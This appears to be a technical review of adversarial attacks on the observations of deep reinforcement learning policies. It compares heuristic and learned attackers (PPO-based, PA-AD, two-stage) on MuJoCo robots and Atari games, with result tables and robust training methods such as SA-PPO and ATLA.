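where ρ is the probability of the perturbation under the updated network divided by its probability under the network that collected the batch. If A is positive, raising ρ makes the perturbation more likely in future. The clip removes any incentive to go too far on the evidence of one batch. With c = 0.2, for example, there is nothing to gain from making a successful perturbation more than 20% more likely in a single update.

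Because the advantage A depends on everything that happens afterwards, PPO can reinforce a perturbation whose damage appears later. Suppose a perturbation at step 200 unbalances a walker, and it falls ten steps later. The fall ends the episode, so the attacker avoids the negative reward of the remaining steps. The perturbation therefore has a high advantage, even if the walker was still earning its usual reward at step 200. HalfCheetah's episodes do not end when the robot falls, so the attacker does best by making it run backwards, which makes the attacker's reward positive.

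PPO computes gradients only for the attacker's own networks. It updates these networks using the perturbations the attacker tried and the rewards that followed. Training only requires running the victim, so the method would also work against a victim that has no gradients, such as a lookup table of moves.

### In what sense is the attack optimal?

Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe their trained attackers. The theorem is about the best policy in the attacker's environment, and PPO may not find that policy. The attacker's network can represent only some policies, it is trained on a limited number of episodes, and training may end with a mediocre attack because the attacker never tried the perturbations that lead to a better one.

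The outcome also depends on settings such as the learning rate, so Zhang and colleagues trained between 100 and 200 attackers against each victim and reported the strongest. Even the strongest was not optimal, since it lowered the average return of an ordinary Hopper victim to 636, and Sun and colleagues later lowered it to 160 with PA-AD within the same budget.

The theorem also assumes that the victim's action depends only on its current observation. Some victims use an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next, so they can respond differently to the same false observation depending on what they saw earlier. The attacker then cannot predict the effect of a perturbation from the robot's position and speed alone.

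In principle, the solution is to count the victim's memory as part of the state. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* notes that its construction extends to victims with memory. A black-box attacker can't read the victim's memory, but it can infer something about it from the episode so far if it has a memory of its own. Zhang and colleagues therefore used an LSTM attacker against every LSTM victim.

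### A victim with no neural network

Zhang and colleagues used an agent with no neural network to test whether the sensitivity of such networks explains the success of observation attacks. The agent moves around a small grid, and its policy is a table that lists the best move for each cell. They computed the table with *policy iteration*, which finds an exact solution for small environments like this one.

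Reaching the target earns 1 point and ends the game. Entering a trap costs 1 point, but the game continues. At each step, the attacker can report that the agent is in one of the four neighbouring cells instead of its true one. Without an attack, the agent goes straight to the target. Under the optimal attack, it enters a trap again and again and never reaches the target, so its total reward falls without limit. (Its discounted value stays finite: with γ = 0.9, it cannot fall below −10.)

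Such an attack can work even if every entry in the table is correct. Suppose a trap is immediately to the right of the agent. The table's action for the agent's cell is up, and its action for the cell above is right. If the attacker reports that the agent is already in the cell above, the agent goes right and enters the trap.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish this weakness in the policy from the weakness of a network that extracts the wrong features from its input. Smoothing a network's output can help with bad features but may not help a policy that must make different moves in neighbouring states.

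However, Zhang and colleagues also computed a policy with a memory of eight internal states, which collected almost the full reward under the same attack. The history of false reports therefore still contained enough information for the agent to reach the target. But they designed this policy for one fixed attacker, and a new attacker trained against it might do better.

The gridworld shows that a policy can be vulnerable without approximation error, but it doesn't show how much this matters for a robot or an Atari agent. A shift of one cell is a large error on a small grid, whereas many Atari attacks change each pixel by less than one brightness level.

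*Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) compares an exact optimal attack with heuristics in another gridworld. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches one of two opposite corners of a 6 × 6 grid, and the attacker can again shift its reported position by one cell. Under the optimal attack, the agent never reached either corner when it started from 27 of the 34 other cells. A version of MinBest achieved this from only 10 cells, but a version of the critic attack did so from 26, so aiming for the worst action was almost as good as planning the whole attack on a grid this small.

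### The first learned attackers

Russo and Proutiere described the attacker's problem as a new environment a year before Zhang and colleagues published their theorem. Russo and Proutiere also trained black-box attackers on larger tasks, including a spacecraft-landing task and the pole and car tasks that Pattanaik and colleagues had used to test the critic attack.

Their main difficulty was the number of possible perturbations. DQN needs a separate output for every action it can choose, and here each possible false observation is an action. They therefore used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains one network to output a single action and another to estimate that action's Q-value. A fixed final layer shrinks any perturbation x that is longer than ε:

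x → min(1, ε / ‖x‖) · x.

This limits the overall length of the perturbation, ‖x‖, instead of the change to each coordinate. To test other budgets, Russo and Proutiere changed ε in this layer without retraining the attacker.

An attacker that does have the victim's network can use its gradients to explore. It sometimes replaces part of its random exploration noise with a gradient step towards the victim's least preferred action, but it still learns from the resulting rewards. On the car task, the victim averaged −103.4 without an attack, −163.2 against attackers trained with ordinary noise, and −173.6 against those trained with gradient guidance. Russo and Proutiere caution that the benefit depends heavily on the settings.

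For Pong, each frame is reduced to four numbers (the height of each paddle and the two coordinates of the ball) so that the attacker doesn't have to choose a whole image. At each step, the attacker moves one of these objects by one pixel, changing one of the four numbers in either direction. This gives it about eight options, few enough for DQN to handle. This attacker lowered a Pong victim's score close to the minimum possible.

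The result is hard to compare with those of other attacks on Pong, because moving a bright ball by one pixel changes a few pixels by a large amount, which a budget of 1/255 per pixel would rule out. The method also requires someone to identify the important objects and write code to redraw them. This is easy in Pong, but much harder in a game with a crowded screen or on a camera image of a road.

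Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also trained a network to generate perturbations, but their reason was speed. Some attacks are too slow to run in real time because they solve a new optimisation problem for every frame, whereas a trained network needs only one forward pass. The network's output passes through ε · tanh(·), which keeps the perturbation between −ε and ε without clipping.

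Their attacker learns from rewards but also needs full access to the victim. If h(s) is the perturbation for state s, the attacker of a DQN victim minimises

[Q(s + h(s), a) − (−r + γ max Q(s′ + h(s′), a′))]²,

where Q is the victim's own network and the maximum runs over the next action a′. This is the usual training objective of DQN with the reward reversed. In normal training, DQN adjusts Q to make the two sides agree. Here Q is fixed, and the attacker adjusts h by following gradients back through the victim's network.

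If the attacker could reduce this error to zero everywhere, the victim's Q-values on the false observations would be correct for a player who wants to lose. The victim would then choose the most damaging action at every step while appearing to choose the best one. With a small budget, the attacker can rarely get the error that low, and a lower error does not guarantee a lower return. In the driving simulator TORCS, the trained network nonetheless did more damage than the gradient sign step.

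### PA-AD: choose the behaviour first, then the perturbation

Sun and colleagues split the attack between a *director*, which learns by reinforcement learning, and an *actor*, which does not learn. The director reads the true state and outputs an intended change in the victim's behaviour. If the victim always takes its highest-scoring action, as DQN victims do, the director outputs a target action, such as "lock the knee". For a robot with continuous torques, it outputs a target torque for each joint. If the victim chooses at random from a list of actions, the director outputs a direction in which to shift their probabilities, with one number per action, summing to zero. For a walker that can swing its leg, take a shorter step or lock its knee, (−0.7, 0, 0.7) moves probability from the swing to the locked knee. The director stores the state, its own output and the victim's negated reward,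 which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use to update it.

The actor uses the victim's gradients to find an observation within the budget that produces the requested behaviour. For a target action â, it maximises π(â | ŝ) minus the probability of the most likely other action. For target torques, it minimises their distance from the victim's output. For a direction d, it maximises ‖π(· | ŝ) − π(· | s)‖ + λ · cos(π(· | ŝ) − π(· | s), d). The first term rewards a large shift in the probabilities, and the second, weighted by λ, rewards a shift in direction d. The actor pushes as far as the budget allows because Sun and colleagues proved that some strongest attack always does so. If the victim's probabilities in one state move along a straight line, its value never falls and then rises again, so stopping partway has no advantage. In practice, the actor takes a single gradient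 sign step, which may miss the target. If the budget is too small to make the walker lock its knee, the director learns from the rewards that this target achieves little and tries others.

This makes the search smaller because the director chooses among behaviours instead of observations. An Atari attacker that outputs perturbations directly has to set 28,224 pixel values at each step, whereas the director picks one of at most 18 moves. On Ant, the director outputs 8 torques instead of 111 changes to the readings, but on HalfCheetah the reduction is only from 17 numbers to 6. Many false observations make the victim act the same way, and the director does not have to try them one by one to find this out. With an exact actor, the best director still gives the strongest possible attack. The single sign step weakens this guarantee, but Sun and colleagues argue that on large tasks an attacker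 loses more from failing to explore a huge set of perturbations than from using an approximate actor. Unlike the direct learned attacker, PA-AD needs the victim's network and gradients.

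## How do the two kinds of attack compare on ordinarily trained policies?

In theory, the best learned attacker is at least as strong as any heuristic, because a heuristic is one of the rules that the attacker could learn. In practice, the outcome depends on whether training finds a good rule. On simulated robots, learned attackers have mostly beaten the heuristics, by widely varying margins. On Atari games, the direct learned attacker barely lowers the return, while PA-AD does more damage than the heuristics.

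Russo and Proutiere made the first systematic comparison in 2019, on the pole, car, spacecraft and Pong tasks described earlier. Their trained attackers lowered the return more than the existing gradient attacks, which they regard as rough approximations of an optimal attack.

Some victims also resisted attack better than others without any special defence. If the victim's action probabilities change by at most L for each unit of change in the observation, the loss of value is at most proportional to L × ε. Victims trained with DDPG, which tends to produce smooth policies of this kind, were more robust, as were victims with a memory.

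All of these attackers worked with short observations. Even the Pong frames had been reduced to four numbers. Later experiments used larger robots and whole images.

### Four simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary PPO victim on each of four MuJoCo robots. Sun and colleagues later added PA-AD, with the same budgets. Their figures for the other attacks are identical to the earlier ones, so they do not count as a second measurement. Each return is an average over 50 episodes:

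| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| No attack | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Critic attack | 1,464 | 3,424 | 5,761 | 4,934 |
| MAD | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Snooping with an imitator | 2,234 | 2,786 | 1,637 | 3,668 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| Direct learned attacker | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
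| PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |
| Gap for the direct learned attacker | 158 | 250 | 1,149 | 1,140 |
| Gap for PA-AD | 634 | 532 | 845 | 2,848 |

Both learned attackers did more damage than every heuristic on every robot. For the direct learned attacker, however, the gap was only about 5% of the clean return on Hopper and 6% on Walker2d, compared with 16% on HalfCheetah and 20% on Ant.

The 250-point gap on Walker2d is also small compared with the variation between episodes. The standard deviation is 654 under Robust Sarsa and 516 under the direct learned attacker, so each 50-episode average is uncertain by roughly 70 to 90 points. The gap is a little over twice what chance alone would typically produce.

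The choice of victim can matter more than the choice between these two attacks. In the 2020 experiments described earlier, Robust Sarsa lowered the score of another ordinarily trained Walker2d victim to 914 with the same budget. That is 422 points lower than Robust Sarsa's result here, and also lower than the direct learned attacker's result.

On Hopper and Walker2d, the gap is small only because Robust Sarsa is so strong. Without it, the gap would grow from 158 to 774 on Hopper, where MAD would be the best heuristic, and from 250 to 1,700 on Walker2d, where snooping would be the best. Robust Sarsa is the only heuristic here that trains a new value function from the victim's rewards, so the heuristic results already include some of the advantage of learning.

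The critic attack did less damage than random noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Sun and colleagues left this attack out of their own table because the PPO policies they attacked have no Q-function.

Snooping is the closest match to the direct learned attacker in access, because neither uses the victim's gradients. Zhang and colleagues trained an imitator on 100 episodes of the victim's behaviour, ran MAD on the imitator, and fed the resulting observations to the victim. The victim's return was lower under the direct learned attacker than under snooping, by about 1,600 on Hopper, 1,700 on Walker2d, 2,300 on HalfCheetah and 4,500 on Ant. The learned attacker still has some advantage in this comparison, because it trains against the victim with access to the reward, while the imitator learns only from recorded observations and actions.

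PA-AD was the strongest attack on three of the robots, and its advantage over the direct learned attacker was largest on Ant, the robot with the most readings. The result on Ant changed little with λ, the weight in the actor's objective. Sun and colleagues tried seven values between 0.2 and 5, and the return stayed between −2,239 and −2,597.

HalfCheetah is the exception. The direct learned attacker cut the victim's reward to −660 without using its gradients, while PA-AD, which uses them, cut it only to −356. One possible reason is that PA-AD reduces the attacker's choices much less on HalfCheetah than on Ant. The direct learned attacker may also have benefited from a longer search, since its result is the best of 100 to 200 trained attackers, compared with 50 for PA-AD.

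### What a negative return means

A robot that stops moving earns almost no reward for forward motion, so its return is near zero. Robust Sarsa came close to this on HalfCheetah and Ant, leaving the victims with 7% and 5% of their clean return. Pictures from Zhang and colleagues show both robots stopping under Robust Sarsa but moving in the opposite direction under the direct learned attacker.

A robot's return keeps falling as it runs backwards. If an Ant episode runs for the full 1,000 steps, a return of −2,580 averages about −2.6 per step, compared with 5.7 without an attack. The victim still coordinates its legs well enough to travel, but in the wrong direction.

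Robust Sarsa reduced Ant's return by 95%, and PA-AD reduced it by 145%, to below zero. Because the return can be negative, a reduction close to 100% does not show that an attack has done nearly all the damage possible.

On Hopper and Walker2d, it is harder to push the return well below zero because a fall ends the episode, so an attacker would have to keep the robot upright while making it travel backwards. Robust Sarsa had already lowered the Hopper victim's return to 794. An attacker that could only make the robot fall sooner could therefore lower it by at most another 794 points, and PA-AD lowered it by another 634.

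### Victims with a memory

Zhang and colleagues also attacked PPO victims with an LSTM memory, which had no defensive training either. Robust Sarsa was the strongest heuristic against all four:

| LSTM victim | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Direct learned attacker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,060 | 811 | 784 | 27 |
| Walker2d | 2,785 | 1,259 | 1,523 | −264 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,609 | 2,899 | −886 | 3,785 |
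| Ant | 5,696 | 1,069 | −513 | 1,582 |

On Walker2d, the heuristic attack lowered the return by 264 more than the learned attack, but returns varied so much between episodes that this difference could easily be chance. On HalfCheetah, the gap between the attacks was more than three times as large for the victim with a memory as for the one without. The memory appeared to help a great deal against Robust Sarsa, which left the victim with about half its clean return, but it gave no protection against the direct learned attacker.

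### A second set of runs

Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the attacks again on the ordinary PPO victims that Zhang and colleagues had released. They also added an attack of their own, which has two stages:

1. They use reinforcement learning to train a *deceptive policy*, which controls the robot directly and tries to earn as little reward as possible.
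2. At each step of the attack, they use the victim's gradients to find an observation within the budget that makes the victim act as much like the deceptive policy as possible.

This two-stage attack combines the two kinds. Its targets come from a deceptive policy trained with reinforcement learning, but that policy never trains against the victim, so it may choose torques that no perturbation within the budget can make the victim produce. PA-AD's director, by contrast, learns from experience which targets work.

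Each return is again an average over 50 episodes:

| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| No attack | 3,290 | 4,491 | 7,102 | 5,861 |
| MAD | 1,869 | 902 | 1,799 | 1,648 |
| Snooping with an imitator | 1,833 | 1,266 | 1,968 | 3,978 |
| Robust Sarsa | 2,808 | 1,299 | 339 | 413 |
| Direct learned attacker | 637 | 880 | −658 | −493 |
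| Two-stage attack | 112 | −30 | −315 | −841 |

The direct learned attacker again did more damage than MAD, snooping and Robust Sarsa on every robot. The gap was again large on HalfCheetah (roughly 1,000) and Ant (roughly 900).

The results on the other two robots show that the gap can change easily. On Hopper, Robust Sarsa lowered the return only to 2,808, compared with 794 in the earlier runs, although the budget was almost the same. The gap on Hopper is 158 in the earlier paper and about 1,200 in the later one. Zhang and colleagues had trained 30 value functions with different settings and reported the strongest attack, so a shorter search may explain Robust Sarsa's weaker result.

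On Walker2d, Qiaoben and colleagues tripled the budget to 0.15. At that budget, MAD, which changes the victim's torques as much as possible, was nearly as harmful as the direct learned attacker, coming within 22 points of it. But the two sets of runs must differ in more than budget, because random noise left this victim with 4,275 points, compared with 3,007 at the smaller budget in the earlier runs.

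The two-stage attack beat the direct learned attacker on three of the four robots. It did about as well as PA-AD (first table) on Hopper and HalfCheetah but much worse on Ant, where PA-AD reached −2,580. The figures come from separate experiments, but they are consistent with the idea that training against the victim helps most on the robot with the most readings.

### Atari: the order changes

Sun and colleagues compared the attacks on 13 game-victim pairs, seven with ordinary DQN victims and six with ordinary A2C victims. The budgets were very small, from about a twentieth of one brightness level to a little over one level. Each return is an average over 1,000 episodes. The table gives results for MinBest and for the strongest heuristic. The heuristics tested were MinBest, MinBest with momentum, MAD and, for DQN victims only, the critic attack.

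| Victim and game | ε | No attack | MinBest | Strongest heuristic | Direct learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 52 (momentum) | 94 | 19 |
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 (momentum) | 20 | −21 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 (critic) | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 12 (with or without momentum) | 34 | 9 |
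| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 (momentum) | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| DQN, Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 775 (momentum) | 1,693 | 256 |
| DQN, Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 26 (momentum) | 202 | 0 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 86 | 74 (momentum) | 353 | 44 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 356 | 46 (MAD) | 1,752 | 4 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | −4 | −11 (momentum) | 20 | −13 |
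| A2C, Alien | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,062 | 940 (momentum) | 1,661 | 507 |
| A2C, Tutankham | 0.001 | 258 | 139 | 134 (momentum) | 260 | 71 |
| A2C, RoadRunner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 9,198 | 5,410 (momentum) | 36,550 | 2,773 |

The direct learned attacker was less effective than MinBest in every pair. In four pairs, the victim's average return was slightly higher under the learned attack than without an attack. The largest drop relative to the clean return was on Seaquest with the DQN victim, from 10,650 to 8,152, but random noise was about as effective, lowering that victim's return to 8,177.

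PA-AD had the lowest average in every pair, though its lead over the best heuristic varied a great deal. Against the DQN victims:

- On Pong, MinBest turned a 21-point win into a 10-point loss, and momentum made it a 14-point loss. PA-AD made the victim lose every game by the maximum of 21 points.
- On RoadRunner, the critic attack lowered the return to 5,765 on average, but with a standard deviation of 12,331, so some episodes must have gone much better for the victim. PA-AD left it with nothing in any episode.
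- On Seaquest, PA-AD's return was only 33 points below that of MinBest with momentum. This is less than the sampling error even with 1,000 episodes, so the two attacks are effectively tied.

In nine of the 13 pairs, the drop in return from the best heuristic was more than 80% of the drop from PA-AD. In the other four (Boxing, both Alien victims and the A2C victim on Tutankham), it was between 57% and 66%. A tester who ran several heuristics would therefore have found most of the damage that PA-AD found, without a trained attacker. Momentum was the best or joint best heuristic in 11 pairs, but on RoadRunner it left the DQN victim with nearly three times the return that the critic attack did. MAD was the best heuristic against the A2C victim on Seaquest but almost useless against the A2C victim on RoadRunner, which kept 31,856 of its 34,367 points.

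Larger budgets did not rescue the direct learned attacker. Sun and colleagues also attacked an ordinary A2C victim on the game BankHeist, averaging over 50 episodes. The victim's clean return was 1,228:

| Budget ε | Random noise | MinBest | MAD | Direct learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1,223 | 972 | 1,095 | 1,132 | 436 |
| 3/255 | 1,064 | 697 | 913 | 928 | 284 |

The direct learned attacker now did more damage than noise, but it was still well behind MinBest.

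### Why the direct learned attacker fails on images

Sun and colleagues trained PA-AD and the direct learned attacker with the same algorithm and number of frames, 5 million against DQN victims and 10 million against A2C victims. They attribute the direct learned attacker's failure to the number of values it has to set at every step, 28,224 pixel values in all.

A rough calculation shows why this is so hard. Suppose that a victim's preference between two actions is a weighted sum of n inputs, and that all the weights have the same size, w. An attacker that moves every input in the right direction shifts the sum by nεw. If it picks each direction at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is only √n × εw. The random perturbation is therefore weaker by a factor of √n:

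| Victim | Inputs n | Strength of a random perturbation compared with the best one |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 17 | about 1/4 |
| Ant | 111 | about 1/11 |
| Atari | 28,224 | 1/168 |

The results with random noise fit this pattern, although real networks are not weighted sums. Noise lowered the Walker2d victim's return by a third but had no effect on the Pong victims.

A learned attacker begins by trying random perturbations. On Walker2d, many of them noticeably change the victim's torques, and the attacker learns from the resulting rewards which perturbations to repeat. On Pong, almost none of them change the victim's move, so the reward rarely changes and the attacker has almost nothing to learn from.

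PA-AD avoids this problem because its actor uses the victim's gradients. Even when an untrained director picks target moves at random, the actor's first attempts already change what the victim does. Russo and Proutiere avoided the problem on Pong with their four-number frames.

A direct learned attacker can also struggle when observations have few inputs. Sun and colleagues tested one on the underpowered car, where an observation has just two readings and the lowest possible return is −200. It lowered a DQN victim's return to −128, while PA-AD lowered it to −199.45 with the same amount of training. Sun and colleagues attribute the direct attacker's weaker result to the task's sparse rewards, which give a learning attacker little feedback. On the pole-balancing task, which has four readings, the two attackers ended up equally strong, though PA-AD got there faster.

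### Larger budgets and newer heuristics on Atari

The gap on Atari also depends on how much the attacker may change the observations. Qiaoben and colleagues attacked DQN victims with larger perturbations, limiting the overall size of each perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. On Pong, where the lowest possible score is −21, every heuristic brought the average score to between −18.3 and −21, so no attacker could have beaten the weakest heuristic by as much as three points. On Qbert, the best heuristic lowered the return from 9,402 to 158, and the two-stage attack lowered it to 14.

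They averaged over only five episodes and left out the direct learned attacker because it is inefficient on images. Their results are better evidence that heuristic attacks can ruin the performance of an ordinarily trained Atari policy than that one strong attack is slightly better than another.

Heuristics have also improved since these comparisons. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* reports that its attack, which needs no interaction with the game, lowered returns on Atari further than existing attacks did. Sun and colleagues measured PA-AD's lead against older heuristics, so a stronger one could narrow it.

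### When the attacker may touch only a few steps

All of the comparisons so far let the attacker alter every observation. The Sun and colleagues who devised the critical-point attack in 2020, a different group from the one behind PA-AD, studied an attacker that must also choose when to act. At each step t, it sets kₜ to 1 if it alters the observation and to 0 if it does not. It tries to make the victim's expected return as low as possible while keeping

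Σ kₜ ≤ N,

where N is much smaller than the number of steps in the episode.

Their trained attacker, the *antagonist*, learns from the victim's reward when to attack and what to aim for. An existing method for fooling neural networks then computes the perturbation. This two-step design is similar to PA-AD's, except that the antagonist can also choose not to attack.

Sun and colleagues report that the antagonist needed to attack fewer than five steps on four MuJoCo tasks, where the action-preference rule of Lin and colleagues does not apply. On Atari, the antagonist also succeeded within five steps, whereas the action-preference rule had attacked 25% of the steps in its original tests.

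The antagonist's advantage over the critical-point attack is less clear. The antagonist doesn't need a hand-made measure of danger, but the critical-point attack had to attack only two steps on Pong and Breakout. Judged by the number of steps attacked, planning a few steps ahead with a good model of the game therefore worked at least as well as training an attacker.

These step counts are not directly comparable with the returns in the tables above, because a successful critical-point attack on Pong makes the victim lose only one point.

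## What happens to policies that had withstood gradient attacks?

The victims in the previous section were not trained to resist attacks. Several groups have since trained policies that keep most of their return under gradient attacks. Some of these policies lose nearly all of it under PA-AD, while others withstand every attack tried within the budget. In the largest recent tests, a carefully tuned Robust Sarsa attack is often as strong as the trained attackers.

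### How to train a robust policy

The best-known method adds a penalty to the training objective. SA-PPO ("SA" stands for state-adversarial) minimises

PPO loss + κ · Σ max D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)),

where D measures how much the action probabilities change, the maximum runs over all ŝ within the budget, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. A larger κ makes the policy less sensitive to false observations, but also less responsive to real changes. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues found that κ = 1 cut the clean return to 1,436, less than half that of an ordinary policy.

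A gradient search for the maximum may miss the worst ŝ. SA-PPO therefore uses *convex relaxation*, which calculates limits that the network's output cannot exceed for any observation within the budget. For example, the toy walker swings its leg if m(s) = 2s₁ − s₂ + 0.5s₃ is positive. In the state where m is 0.2, an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can shift m by at most 0.175, so m stays between 0.025 and 0.375 and the leg always swings. In a neural network, the calculation passes such limits through each layer in turn, and they remain valid but become wider than the true range.

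SA-DQN applies the same idea to a list of moves. If a* is the victim's preferred action in the true state s, the penalty for that state is

max{max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c},

where the inner maximum runs over all ŝ within the budget and all actions a other than a*. Suppose c is 1. If some false observation gives a rival action a Q-value of 12 and a* only 10, the penalty is 2. Once a* leads by at least 1 on every allowed observation, the penalty stays at −1, so training has no reason to widen the lead.

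RADIAL minimises an upper bound on the training loss under attack. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes the version for PPO. If an action turned out better than expected, RADIAL uses the lowest probability that any allowed observation could give it, and if the action turned out worse, the highest. For example, if a walker swings its leg with probability 0.9 but an attack could lower that to 0.6, RADIAL uses 0.6 when the swing turned out better than expected.

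Both methods consider one step at a time. WocaR, short for worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning, also looks ahead. It trains a second Q-network towards the target

r + γ min Q(s′, â),

where the minimum runs over the actions that an attacker could induce in the next state s′. The policy then learns to prefer actions that keep a high value even if the attack continues. WocaR gets the range of inducible actions from convex relaxation, so it needs neither a trained attacker nor extra episodes.

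Zhang and colleagues instead put their direct learned attacker into the training loop. Their method, *alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA), repeats two steps:

1. Keep the attacker fixed, run the policy on falsified observations, and update the policy with PPO.
2. Keep the policy fixed, run the attacker against it, and update the attacker with PPO.

The aim is to correct weaknesses that would remain even in a smoother network, such as those of the gridworld agent, which has no neural network. Training took 5 million steps on the three smaller robots, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO. The strongest version also gives the policy an LSTM memory and adds the SA penalty. On Ant, the penalty raised the lowest return under attack from 716 to 3,765.

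Sun and colleagues used this strongest version in their comparisons, and it is the "ATLA" in the two robot tables that follow. They also trained PA-ATLA, which replaces ATLA's direct learned attacker with PA-AD.

### Attacks that robust policies survive too easily

SA-PPO penalises the same change in the policy's actions that MAD maximises, so withstanding MAD shows mainly that the training achieved its objective. On HalfCheetah, the SA-PPO victim earned a reward of 3,632 without an attack and 3,624 under MAD, but only 3,028 under the direct learned attacker. A small change in torque can still do harm if it points in the worst direction at each of 1,000 steps.

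The critic attack is even less informative here. According to Zhang and colleagues, it raised the SA-PPO victim's return from 3,705 to 3,789 on Hopper, from 4,487 to 4,875 on Walker2d, and from 4,292 to 4,805 on Ant. On the fourth robot, HalfCheetah, it lowered the return by 43 points.

The increases on Walker2d and Ant are too large to be chance, but they are not unique to the critic attack, since random noise produced similar increases, to 4,867 and 4,986. This is probably because the penalty keeps the policy from performing its best on true observations, so a small shift in the observations can improve its performance by accident.

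### Three kinds of robust policy on four robots

Sun and colleagues attacked all three kinds of victim with the usual budgets. Each return is an average over 50 episodes:

| Robot and victim | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Direct learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper, ATLA | 3,291 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
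| Hopper, PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,145 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2d, ATLA | 3,842 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d, PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 4,024 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah, ATLA | 6,157 | 5,790 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| HalfCheetah, PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 5,961 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
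| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant, ATLA | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant, PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

The most striking result is on Ant, where PA-AD made the SA-PPO robot walk backwards. Against the same policy, MAD did no damage, Robust Sarsa reduced the return by about a fifth, and the direct learned attacker reduced it by about two fifths. The ATLA policy on Ant scored 4,136 points under Robust Sarsa but only 220 under PA-AD, even though it had trained against a learned attacker throughout.

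Robust training was still worthwhile. On every robot, the lowest return in each of these rows exceeds the ordinary victim's lowest, and it rises from SA-PPO to ATLA to PA-ATLA. But robust training can lower clean return. On HalfCheetah, the SA-PPO victim kept 69% of its clean return under PA-AD, but that clean return was only about half of the ordinary victim's 7,117.

Policies also best resist the kind of attacker they trained against. Under PA-AD, PA-ATLA kept 1,000 to 2,800 more points than ATLA, but it kept slightly fewer under the direct learned attacker. On Hopper, the direct learned attacker lowered the PA-ATLA victim's return to 1,529, while PA-AD lowered it only to 2,521.

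### Is the gap larger for robust policies?

These results suggest that heuristics miss more damage on robust policies than on ordinary ones. The next table tests this by subtracting the return under each learned attacker from the return under Robust Sarsa:

| Attacker and victim | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-AD, ordinary PPO | 634 | 532 | 845 | 2,848 |
| PA-AD, SA-PPO | 274 | 2,766 | 771 | 4,708 |
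| PA-AD, ATLA | 1,012 | 2,015 | 2,230 | 3,916 |
| PA-AD, PA-ATLA | 481 | 1,718 | 1,386 | 1,138 |
| Direct learned attacker, ordinary PPO | 158 | 250 | 1,149 | 1,140 |
| Direct learned attacker, SA-PPO | 54 | 900 | 255 | 901 |
| Direct learned attacker, ATLA | 472 | −424 | −252 | 371 |
| Direct learned attacker, PA-ATLA | 1,473 | 516 | 354 | 430 |

Robust Sarsa was usually the strongest heuristic attack, but MAD was slightly stronger against SA-PPO on Walker2d, and the critic attack was slightly stronger against ATLA on Hopper. Using those results instead would shrink the gaps a little but wouldn't change any of the comparisons below.

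With PA-AD as the attacker, the gap is larger for ATLA than for ordinary PPO on all four robots. For SA-PPO, it is larger only on Walker2d and Ant. On Hopper, Robust Sarsa had already eliminated most of SA-PPO's return, so PA-AD could not reduce it much further.

Sun and colleagues trained a second set of ATLA victims for half as long or less. The gap for PA-AD was again larger than for ordinary PPO on every robot, at 872, 1,889, 2,925 and 3,080 points in the order of the table.

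Counting points hides part of the difference, because a robust policy usually loses less in total. One can also ask how much of the drop caused by PA-AD a tester would have found with Robust Sarsa alone:

| Victim | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 79% | 85% | 89% | 66% |
| SA-PPO | 90% | 20% | 31% | 16% |
| ATLA | 51% | 23% | 38% | 24% |

By this measure, Robust Sarsa gives a good estimate of how vulnerable ordinary policies are, but a poor one for seven of the eight robust policies. On HalfCheetah, the gap in points is slightly smaller for SA-PPO than for ordinary PPO, but Robust Sarsa revealed less than a third of the damage to SA-PPO.

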